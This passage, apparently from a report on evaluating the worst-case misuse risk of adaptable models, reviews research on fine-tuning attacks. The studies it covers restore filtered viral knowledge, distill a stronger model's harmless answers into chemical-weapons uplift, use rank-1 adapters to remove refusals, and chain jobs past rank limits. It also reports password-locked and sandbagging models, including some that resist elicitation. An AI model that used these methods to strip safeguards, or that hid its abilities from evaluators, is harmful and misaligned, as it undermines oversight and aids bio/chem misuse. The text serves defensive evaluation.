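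### Restoring knowledge to biological models

Some open-weight models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. Their developers often leave data on viruses out of training as a safeguard, but most of that data is public, so an attacker can easily collect it.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, they measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. The score is the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viruses by 0.124 and left it almost unchanged on everything else.

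They then fine-tuned filtered models on the sequences they had removed. The most expensive ability to recover was the largest model's general ability to predict viral sequences. This took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which comes to $47 to $79 at their price of $4 an hour. Restoring the ability to predict mutations cost less. Larger models cost more to restore, partly because they had lost more, so the cost could become a real obstacle for much bigger models, though it would have to rise far above $79.

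Training on data that the filter had allowed also restored some of the filtered model's ability to predict viral mutations. Training it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between it and the unfiltered model, which had not had this training. On a second set of tests, with no proteins related to the training data, it closed 33%. An evaluator who tries only the removed data will miss this method, which adapters can use even if they cannot get the removed data. The study covers one family of models, with one training run for each model, and did not try attacks that need less compute than full fine-tuning.

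Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, attacked Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100-hours, which costs about $87 at $3 an hour, raised the model's average correlation on a similar mutation test from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without a filter.

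But Wei and colleagues also reached a correlation of 0.159 without changing the weights. They used 5,600 labelled examples to fit a simple formula to the model's internal activity, and it predicted the mutations about as well as the fine-tuned model did. Evo 2 evidently held much of the relevant information already, although its ordinary output didn't show it. Fine-tuning had therefore largely elicited a capability rather than added one, and eliciting it took only a few thousand labelled examples instead of a large collection of genomes. Wei and colleagues stress that correlations this low are of little practical use to an attacker.

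They also tested how much of the missing data an attacker needs. After 50 steps of training on related species, which took 0.72 H100-hours, the model predicted the sequences of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences. Training helped much less with a whole genus the model had never seen, bringing a partial improvement after 1,000 steps in one case and no significant improvement after 2,000 steps in another. An attacker can probably do without many of the removed documents, as long as the ones they have include something closely related to those they lack.

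### What a stronger model can supply

Companies that host powerful models train them to refuse dangerous questions and often screen their answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues asked whether the answers that get through could still make an open model more dangerous. They took four open models whose refusals others had already removed, and fine-tuned each on a stronger model's answers to about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons and calculated the share of the performance gap that each had recovered:

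PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score, W is the open model before training, F is the same model after training, and S is the stronger model with its safeguards bypassed. A result of 0 means that training did not change the open model's score, and 1 means that the trained model matched the stronger model's score.

Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered between 25% and 39% of the gap on average for the four models. Training them on their own answers recovered less than 5%, so the gain came from the stronger model's knowledge and not simply from practice. Screening the stronger model's answers made little difference. One heavily guarded version of Claude refused 99.9% of the original harmless questions, but the researchers found others that it would answer. Training on those answers recovered 49% of the gap, compared with 47% for answers from an unguarded model.

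Kaunismaa and colleagues also compared training on harmless answers with training on dangerous ones. Dangerous answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, and harmless answers from the same branch of chemistry recovered 33.7%, about two thirds as much. The harmless answers drew on much of the same knowledge as the dangerous ones, although the researchers' slides describe them as everyday chemistry, which makes them sound unrelated to weapons. Training on answers from more distant subjects, including biology and general engineering, recovered only 7% to 18%. The slides leave open whether the method would work as well in fields such as biology that depend more on knowledge.

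A language model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers that came partly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model trained on Claude's answers might score well just because its style resembled theirs. The low scores after training on distant subjects are evidence against this, since the training answers on those subjects had much the same style.

The most serious result for a safety claim came from changing only the stronger model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4, released less than a year later, and kept the same attack method, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71% of the original gap instead of 39%. Training on the newer model's harmless answers helped Llama more than training on the older model's dangerous ones.

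An adapter's access to data therefore grows whenever someone releases a stronger model. Suppose a base model scores 40 on a dangerous-capability test, and a well-guarded commercial model would score 60 without its safeguards. An attacker who recovers 39% of the gap brings the base model to about 48. A year later, the same attacker uses answers from a better model to recover 71% of the gap, which brings the score to about 54. That increase of about 6 points would use up a 6-point margin set by the evaluator at release.

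Although the evaluator can't test with a future model, a developer often has an unreleased model that is stronger than anything on sale, and can use its answers to approximate those attackers will be able to buy in a year. It can also repeat the training with answers from several past models and extrapolate, as with compute. The Heron-1 claim omits text from other models. It should include such text in the adversary's data and expire early when a new model clearly outperforms the one that supplied the evaluator's training examples.

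### Experts and restricted data

Few evaluators can pay for as much expert writing as a rich attacker could, but they can measure how much it improves the model's score. An evaluator who commissions 2,000 examples can train on 500, 1,000 and all 2,000, and check whether the score is still rising. Kaunismaa and colleagues did this with their synthetic data and found that some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, while others improved up to 10,000. Averaging across tasks would hide those where more data still helps.

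Proprietary data is harder to account for because the evaluator may not know what exists. A pharmaceutical company's failed experiments, for example, could teach a model things that no published paper contains. One substitute is to train the model on half of the test questions and score it on the other half. Those questions are closer to the test than the examples most attackers could find, but the model still lacks any knowledge that only the company has.

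*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels, based on how much training on it would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and controlling newly created data of concern. If governments adopt such levels, an evaluator could state which ones the claim assumes an adapter cannot obtain. Until then, the evaluator should specify what "restricted" means, since the word can describe both data on a locked laboratory server and data on a website that asks for an email address. The claim should also lapse if data it assumes is out of reach leaks.

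### Overlap between training and test questions

The evaluator wants training data close to the test, which makes it easy to include test questions by accident. Suppose 20 of 100 test questions also appear in the training data, and the model answers all 20 correctly but only 35% of the other 80. Its score of 48% then overstates its real ability, which is 35%.

This mistake is on the safe side for an absolute pass mark, but not always for a marginal comparison. If the existing models had seen the questions and the new one had not, R′ is too high and the new model appears to add less risk than it does. Overlap can also distort the curve of score against compute, because the model quickly memorises the shared questions and its score then seems to level off.

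Removing only exact copies of test items from the training data is not enough. The genome model's success with an unseen species shows how much data from a close relative can help, and two questions based on the same paper may be just as closely related. Maiwald and colleagues removed training sequences that resembled their test sequences, and Kaunismaa and colleagues excluded from their dangerous dataset anything that mentioned a substance in the test tasks. Evaluators of language models can keep whole papers or topics out of the training data and report separate scores for questions related and unrelated to that data.

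However, an attacker has no reason to avoid overlap. If the dangerous task is in a public document, training on that document is a realistic attack, and the evaluator should run it. The score with overlap shows what an attacker could do on that task. Evaluators still need the score without overlap to see whether the model could manage tasks that nobody has written up.

### Harmless tests in place of harmful ones

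Scores on harmless stand-in questions can overstate or understate what an adapted model can do. O'Brien and colleagues found that attacks on a model's internal activity were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the test did not list the options. They suspect that the attacked models had learned tricks for choosing between answers. Wei and colleagues found that 100 steps of training made Evo 2 much better at predicting viral sequences but hardly changed its predictions of how severe a disease the viruses cause.

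The problem remains when evaluators test on the harmful task itself, because someone still has to judge the answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in good answers to see whether their scoring methods would notice. Counting expected keywords caught 10.5% of the mistakes, while having a language model compare each answer with reference answers caught 50.9%. The language model method agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 88% of the time, compared with 72% for always preferring the longer answer. An evaluator who relies on keywords may give a high score to instructions that would fail.

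Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet connects their measurements to biological risk. But an evaluator can test a few of the real tasks with experts, under secure conditions, and check whether the harmless test ranks models in the same order.

### Keeping the data and weights secure

A thorough test creates the kind of danger it is meant to guard against, because it leaves the evaluator with a collection of dangerous documents, sorted by usefulness, and a model trained on them. Even a list of what a filter removed would save an attacker much of the work of assembling a dataset. The altered model may be easier to steal than the original, since an adapter file is small and works with weights the developer is about to publish.

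Researchers have chosen different levels of secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, which is defensible because their subject was a fairly harmless stand-in. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code, although all their sequences came from public sources. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms and did not release the altered gpt-oss. Kaunismaa and colleagues left out their exact tasks and told the models' developers before publishing.

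Keeping the training data secret makes the result harder to check, because outside reviewers cannot tell whether the data was any good, and poor data is one of the easiest ways to get a reassuring score. A developer can let reviewers inspect the data and query the altered model on its secured computers, without giving them copies. Before training, it should decide who may have access and when to delete the weights. It should also keep the settings and a record of the data sources so that an authorised team could repeat the run. Deleting everything on the day of release would be a mistake, because the developer will need to repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

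## Whether a limit on adapter rank limits what an adapter can do

An evaluator can only estimate an attacker's compute and data. Rank looks easier to control, because a company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can refuse to train adapters above a chosen rank. If low-rank adapters could not make a model dangerous, the evaluator could test only those adapters and make a firmer claim.

The arithmetic is encouraging. A rank-r adapter on a d by d matrix trains 2dr numbers, or parameters, while the matrix itself has d². For d = 8,192 and r = 32:

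2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288

8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

The adapter has 0.78% as many parameters as the matrix, and at rank 1 it would have 0.02%. For the whole of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports about 2.5 million trained parameters at rank 1 (0.03% of the model's size) and 81 million at rank 32 (1.1%).

A rank limit restricts the variety of the changes. If x is the input to a weight matrix W, a rank-1 adapter changes the output from Wx to

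Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are lists of numbers fixed by training. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only add more or less of one pattern, b. A rank-32 adapter can add 32 patterns in any mixture. But the limit does not restrict how large b is, and every adapted matrix gets its own patterns. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such matrices. How much protection the limit gives therefore depends on how much variety an attack needs.

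### Removing refusals

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, and an activation can contain more or less of it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calculated one direction for each model from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing that direction from the activations at every layer made the models refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

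Removing one direction from a matrix's output means subtracting a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. This change has the form b(a · x), so it has rank 1. An adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, can therefore suppress refusals if the attacker applies it to enough of the matrices.

Later work found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal depends on families of directions, called cones, and that every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions. *Minionese* (2026) describes a study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for recognising that a request is harmful and another for refusing it, so a model can still detect a harmful request after it has stopped refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found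 a distinct direction for each. Adding or subtracting any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but removing one left other components of refusal in place.

These findings weaken the claim that refusal has a single cause, but they don't make a rank limit much more useful. Removing five directions from a matrix's output is a change of rank 5 at most, and an attacker may not need to remove all five. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block most ordinary customers' adapters, and it would still allow the rank-1 attack.

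### Drawing out an ability the model already has

Elicitation can also work with very few trained parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small random selections of a model's parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Even a rank-1 adapter on a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 16,384 parameters.

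Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for each. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiments. Larger runs on harder problems gave similar results across ranks, and the models learned to check their work and go back over mistakes with either method.

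A low-rank adapter can be enough for this kind of reinforcement learning because the training gives the model little information to store. An attempt that earns a single right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters. DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero run had 5.3 million attempts, which supplied about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results. The one-bit estimate applies to the common methods that learn from a final reward, and other methods could extract more.

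*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest adapter that still works. Its method, TinyLoRA, multiplies fixed random matrices by a few trained numbers, which many or all of the model's layers can share. In the main experiments, the change to each weight matrix had a rank of at most 2, so it would satisfy almost any rank limit. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with as many numbers reached only 83%.

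That gain of 15 points depends on a low starting score. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues give the untrained model 88.2% on the same test, a figure they took from another study, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The results on harder problems are more convincing:

| Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
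| 392 | 54.4 |
| 6,272 | 53.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training thirteen numbers produced about two thirds of the improvement that full fine-tuning did, and training 196 produced 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge, and that training mainly had to change its style, for example by getting it to write longer solutions.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Qwen's models may have seen similar problems in their original training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen's for the same performance. These results don't justify assuming that training 13 parameters could bring out an ability to plan laboratory work. But larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their full fine-tuning score, so a rank limit that restricts elicitation in today's model may not do so in a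 larger successor.

In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, removing refusals accounted for most of the model's final score on Gryphon, the test about creating biological threats. Given these results, an attacker limited to low-rank adapters could probably have achieved most of the increase that came from removing refusals.

### Adding knowledge

A rank limit is most likely to help when an attacker has to teach the model something new. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters of the usual low ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning's changes to the weights had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets, but that low-rank adapters fell behind once the training data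 exceeded their capacity.

A rough calculation shows where that might happen. Thinking Machines cite research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and note that a language model's usual prediction error corresponds to about 1 bit per token of text. An adapter with P parameters could then memorise about 2P tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 5 million tokens at rank 1 and 162 million at rank 32. The table applies the same calculation to some of the datasets discussed earlier:

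| Training text | Tokens | Rank needed to memorise it in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Kaunismaa and colleagues' harmless chemistry answers | 9.7 million | 2 |
| The 20,000 expert examples in the Heron-1 claim | 20 million | 4 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' biological-threat documents | About 150 million | 30 |
| A large collection of scientific text | 1 billion | 200 |

A rank limit of 32 would rule out only the last row. The expert examples would cost $1 million to write, yet they would fit in a rank-4 adapter. In a larger model, the same data would fit at an even lower rank, because bigger matrices mean more parameters per unit of rank.

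The calculation is only a guide. An attacker doesn't need the model to memorise every word, so the useful content of a dataset is smaller than the table's estimate. But the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from artificial data and very long training, so a real adapter may store less than that.

An evaluator can measure the useful content more directly with the method in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. During the first pass through the data, the evaluator records the model's error on each new example before training on it, then subtracts the finished model's average error on unseen examples. The sum of these differences estimates how much the model has learned that applies beyond the training set. If the difference averaged 0.1 bits per token over 20 million tokens, the total would be 2 million bits, which a rank-1 adapter could hold. According to *Bits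 That Count*, a 2026 study that uses this measure, eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and the measured capacity limits predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning.

Material with no pattern is the hardest for an adapter to learn, because the model has to store every item separately. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) tested this with artificial pairings that were difficult to predict. In one setting, the best adapter, at rank 256, had a final error 3.15 nats above the lowest achievable, compared with 1.47 for full fine-tuning. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Unlike a textbook explanation, a long list of unrelated laboratory measurements might be similarly hard for an adapter to learn.

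An adapter that is too small for its data may still learn, only more slowly. Thinking Machines found that training became less efficient, but did not find a distinct floor below which the error could not fall. An attacker could therefore make up some of the difference with more compute, since supervised training takes little of it. An attacker can also put missing facts in the prompt. A rank limit makes it harder to add a large body of knowledge, but the evaluator still has to measure how much harder.

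### Why a higher rank limit cannot lower the true maximum

Every rank-8 adapter can be rewritten as a rank-16 adapter by adding eight columns of zeros to B and eight rows of any numbers to A. The product BA stays the same, and so does the model. The changes possible at rank 8 are therefore a subset of those possible at rank 16, which are a subset of those possible with full fine-tuning. If S∗(b, r) is the true maximum when the adversary has budget b and may use any rank up to r, then

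S∗(b, 8) ≤ S∗(b, 16) ≤ S∗(b, full)

The comparison assumes that the rest of the budget stays the same and that the attacker can still train a smaller adapter. A proven upper bound for full fine-tuning would therefore also cover every adapter on the same matrices.

But the evaluator has only the tested maximum S′, and a search with more freedom can produce a worse result. In the mathematics results above, an adapter with 392 trained numbers scored slightly higher than one with 6,272. The difference may be chance, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume the largest run will score highest. Thinking Machines found that on a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on another.

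Full fine-tuning can also damage the model. Biderman and colleagues found that adapters preserved more of the original model's performance outside the training subject. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that even when the two methods perform equally well on the training task, they change the weights in structurally different ways, and adapters often preserve more of what the model learned earlier. Suppose full fine-tuning teaches a model more biology but weakens its ability to carry out long tasks, and the model scores 44 on a dangerous-capability test. The same model with a rank-16 adapter that teaches it less biology but leaves its other skills intact might score 48. An evaluator who tested only the fully fine-tuned model would underestimate the danger both from attackers limited to adapters and from attackers with full access, who could train the adapter too.

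### Several small changes can make a large one

A limit on each training job doesn't limit the total change if customers can run one job after another. Suppose the first job adds B₁A₁ to a weight matrix, and the second starts from the altered model and adds B₂A₂. The total change is

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [B₁ B₂] [A₁ ; A₂]

where the brackets put the two B matrices side by side and stack the two A matrices. If each job has rank 32, the total can have rank 64. As Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, explain, a matrix has rank r or less exactly when it is a sum of r products of a single column and a single row. Each job can contribute up to 32 new products.

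Eight jobs could therefore add up to rank 256. With 256 jobs, the total could reach rank 8,192, which is enough to make any change to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. An attacker would seldom need that many. Biderman and colleagues estimate that 10 to 100 typical adapters would together have as high a rank as the changes made by full fine-tuning.

This applies when each job adds a new adapter to the result of the last one. If a later job only continues training the same adapter, its rank stays the same. The algebra shows only what total change is possible, and training in stages might not find as good a solution as training everything at once. Without an experiment on the model itself, the evaluator should assume that training in stages can do as well, and should define the rank limit as a limit on the rank of the total difference from the base model.

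### What formal guarantees assume

Shang and colleagues offer a way to enforce such a total. Their method lets someone who has fine-tuned a model prove, without revealing the weights, that the change stays within an agreed rank, size or number of altered weights. For a matrix of up to 4,096 by 4,096, the chance of a false proof passing the rank check is less than 1 in 2²⁴³ if the underlying cryptography is secure. Because the proof compares the final model with a trusted original, a series of small jobs cannot hide a large total change. But it shows only that the change has the permitted form, so a rank-1 adapter that removed every refusal would pass. Shang and colleagues state that the proof doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

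Other researchers derive guarantees from the small size of an adapter, using statistical limits called PAC-Bayes bounds. These limit a trained model's average error on new examples, based on its training error and how much information it takes to describe the learned change. Smaller adapters take less information to describe, so their bounds are tighter. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the method to models that check other models' answers for safety. The guarantee holds only while the checked model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. The method can in principle be applied to full fine-tuning, but the changes usually take too much information to describe for the bound to be useful. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to make the learned change small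 enough for useful bounds in reinforcement learning.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and calls this kind of bound a safety certificate. For Llama 2 models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, the bound rose from 0.856 at rank 4 to 1.071 at rank 64. Any value of 1 or more is uninformative, so the paper treats rank 32 as the practical limit for a dataset of that size and describes adapters with a bound below 1 as certified safe. The term "safety certificate" is misleading for anyone concerned with misuse, because the bound indicates how well an adapter's training will carry over to new requests. If an attacker trained the adapter on harmful answers, a low bound would mean that the attack worked reliably. A safety claim also has to cover the most dangerous adapter anyone could train, but the certificate covers only one that someone has already trained.

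Guarantees against changes to a model's inputs don't fill this gap either. *Position* (2025) describes randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many slightly altered inputs and certifies that small changes to the input won't alter the result. The certificate assumes the weights stay fixed.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, write that no existing method for making models resist harmful training came with a theoretical guarantee. They propose one that rescales parts of the network, which leaves its answers unchanged but forces training to take much smaller steps. They prove that this slows training, assuming that the error changes smoothly with the weights and that the person training the model doesn't deliberately undo the rescaling. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training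 by enlarging the model, using extra resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers the number of training steps, not the score an attacker could eventually reach.

A real bound would have to connect the size of a change to its effect. Suppose the test score could rise by at most L points for each unit of change in the weights. Then for every change Δ of size ε or less,

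s(M + Δ) ≤ s(M) + Lε

A rank limit doesn't set ε, because a rank-1 change can be as large as the attacker likes. A limit on the size of the change would set ε, but L would still have to hold for every change, including those that remove refusals. When OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, the model's score on Gryphon rose from 0 to 62.5. If the size limit allowed a change that large, any valid bound would have to allow for at least that increase, even if most changes of the same size did nothing dangerous.

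### Which ranks, layers and learning rates to test

Neither the arithmetic nor these guarantees can replace testing, so the evaluator should test a range of ranks, from the lowest possible up to the highest total rank an attacker could build. If a company allows rank 32 and eight successive jobs, ranks 1, 8, 32 and 256 are a reasonable choice. The evaluator should also run at least one attack as a real series of eight jobs, because a single rank-256 run may give a different result.

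The adapter should cover every layer the attacker could change. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. Thinking Machines got much better results when they also adapted the other large matrices, which hold most of the weights. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, rank-256 adapters on only the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on only the other matrices, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. An attack that adapts only the attention matrices would therefore be a poor basis for a safety claim, unless the company prevents customers from changing anything else.

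The learning rate can matter more than the rank. Rosati and colleagues retrained versions of Llama 3.1 that researchers had altered to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The version altered with a method called TAR started at 0.290 accuracy on the WMDP-Bio test. At the lowest learning rate, it had reached only 0.307 after 510 steps, so an evaluator who tried only that rate would have concluded that TAR worked. At five times that rate, it reached 0.609 after about 126 steps.

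Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under about 100 steps. An evaluator who used the same rate for both would handicap at least one of them. Trying five rates, each three times the last, covers an 81-fold range, which the evaluator should extend if the highest score comes at either end. Adapters also lost more performance than full fine-tuning when each step used many examples, so some runs should use small batches, such as 32 examples.

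Testing four ranks at five learning rates takes 20 adapter runs, and five full fine-tuning runs bring the total to 25. At the earlier estimate of $154 per run for supervised training on 300 million tokens, all 25 would cost less than $4,000. Reinforcement learning is too expensive to repeat this often, but low and high ranks performed so similarly in it that one or two ranks may be enough. The evaluator can choose the learning rate with short runs, then lower it somewhat for the long one.

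The test should include full fine-tuning whenever the weights will be public, because attackers then face no rank limit. It should also include full fine-tuning for a hosted model if customers can run an unlimited series of jobs, if the training data exceed what the largest permitted adapter could hold, or if scores are still rising at the highest rank tested. For example, if the best scores at ranks 8, 32 and 256 are 41, 44 and 47, the evaluator has no reason to think that 47 is close to the maximum. If they are 47, 48 and 48, full fine-tuning is less urgent for a host that limits total rank to 256.

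## Checking that the search was strong enough

The safety claim needs a margin m above the tested maximum S′, however many budgets, datasets, ranks and learning rates the evaluator tries. The margin should reflect how much this evaluator's methods tend to miss. One way to measure this is to hide a known ability in a model and see how much of it the evaluator's team can recover.

### Planting an ability

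In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, the models scored poorly, but the experimenters knew what they could do. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

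On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model did better than the weak model but often stayed well below its own score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of safety tests like the one on Claude 3, where Anthropic trained the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

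Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and needed no examples, recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that was very poor at the subject, so training found few correct solutions to reward.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, in which prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, failed.

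Le and colleagues then got steering to work by changing how they applied it. They set the pattern to the level it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. (Above 100%, the steered model scored slightly higher than the unlocked one.) In one model, accuracy hardly changed until the pattern was well on the way to its honest level, then rose sharply. An evaluator who had moved the pattern only 40% of the way would have seen almost no improvement and might have dismissed the method.

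The share recovered gives the evaluator a number to work with. Suppose a model scores 5 while locked and 60 with the password, and a team that doesn't know the password raises its score to 52. The recovery rate is

r = (52 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 47 / 55 ≈ 85%

Now suppose the same team fine-tunes the model that the developer wants to release, and the score rises from s₀ to S′. If the team again finds a share r of what is there to find, the margin should be

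m = (S′ − s₀) × (1 − r) / r

Fine-tuning raised the score from 20 to 48. A recovery rate of 85% gives a margin of about 5 points, so the true maximum could be about 53, below the danger threshold of 60. At a recovery rate of 70%, it could be exactly 60.

One planted ability is too few to estimate r. When Le and colleagues tried their method on models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. At 44%, the possible true maximum in the example would be about 84. The evaluator should therefore plant several abilities in different ways and consider the worst result as well as the average. Different people should do the hiding and the recovering, because a team that knows how an ability was hidden can pick the method that recovers it.

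### Why the recovery rate may not carry over

The password experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that if a few rounds of prompting can recover a planted ability, success is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a more capable model. A failure can be just as uninformative if locking destroyed the ability.

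Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways a password lock may differ from a natural obstacle. A lock can be a simple rule, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained the model to do the task well, so the skill may have been unusually easy to recover. And the weak answers the model gave without the password were imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. A model that was never trained in a skill might never produce a success to reward.

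In an experiment with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. All of them eventually unlocked, but an evaluator who had set the amount of data by practising on models locked by fine-tuning would have stopped too soon on the others.

Success with one kind of lock is also weak evidence of success with another. Le and colleagues found that the pattern for undoing a password lock did not undo sandbagging caused by a prompt instruction. Their method also failed to restore coherent answers in a model protected by circuit breaking. It needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have for an ability that nobody has seen the model use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training a model to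 comply with harmful requests was not enough to recover abilities it was hiding, although earlier work had suggested it might be.

A model might resist training meant to reveal its abilities. Braun, Jang and colleagues found in *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* (2025) that models trained to resist sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and that their written reasoning revealed the resistance. In 2026, Finke and colleagues trained a model that withstood prompting and some kinds of further training.

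Planted abilities also test only elicitation. The recovery rate doesn't measure how well a team can teach a model biology it never learned, so a claim that depends on capability addition needs other evidence. The evaluator could give the team an older open-weight model, withhold later research from the team, and compare its best score with the highest anyone has since reached. This comparison covers both natural and added abilities. It would probably overstate the recovery rate, because even the best published score may fall short of the model's true maximum.

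### Using attacks of different kinds

A team can be very good at fine-tuning and still miss an attack that works in another way. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared five attacks that change only the prompt with six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. The original model scored 0.70 on the WMDP-Bio test, where guessing gives about 0.25. These are the results for four of the eight unlearning methods:

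| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (a form of circuit breaking) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering recovered nearly all of it. TAR was the most resistant, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

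Che and colleagues also asked whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. They then repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Fine-tuning is therefore a fairly cautious guide to what a user could do with prompts alone. But the exceptions rose from one to five with the institute's attack, and the comparison doesn't show how much a better tampering attack would have found.

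Similar attacks tended to succeed or fail on the same models, so the eleven attacks provided fewer than eleven independent checks. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. LoRA and full fine-tuning were exceptions, with results that differed considerably even from each other. An evaluator with limited time will therefore learn more from a few dissimilar attacks than from many variations on one. However, all the unlearned models were made from one original model, so other models may show different patterns.

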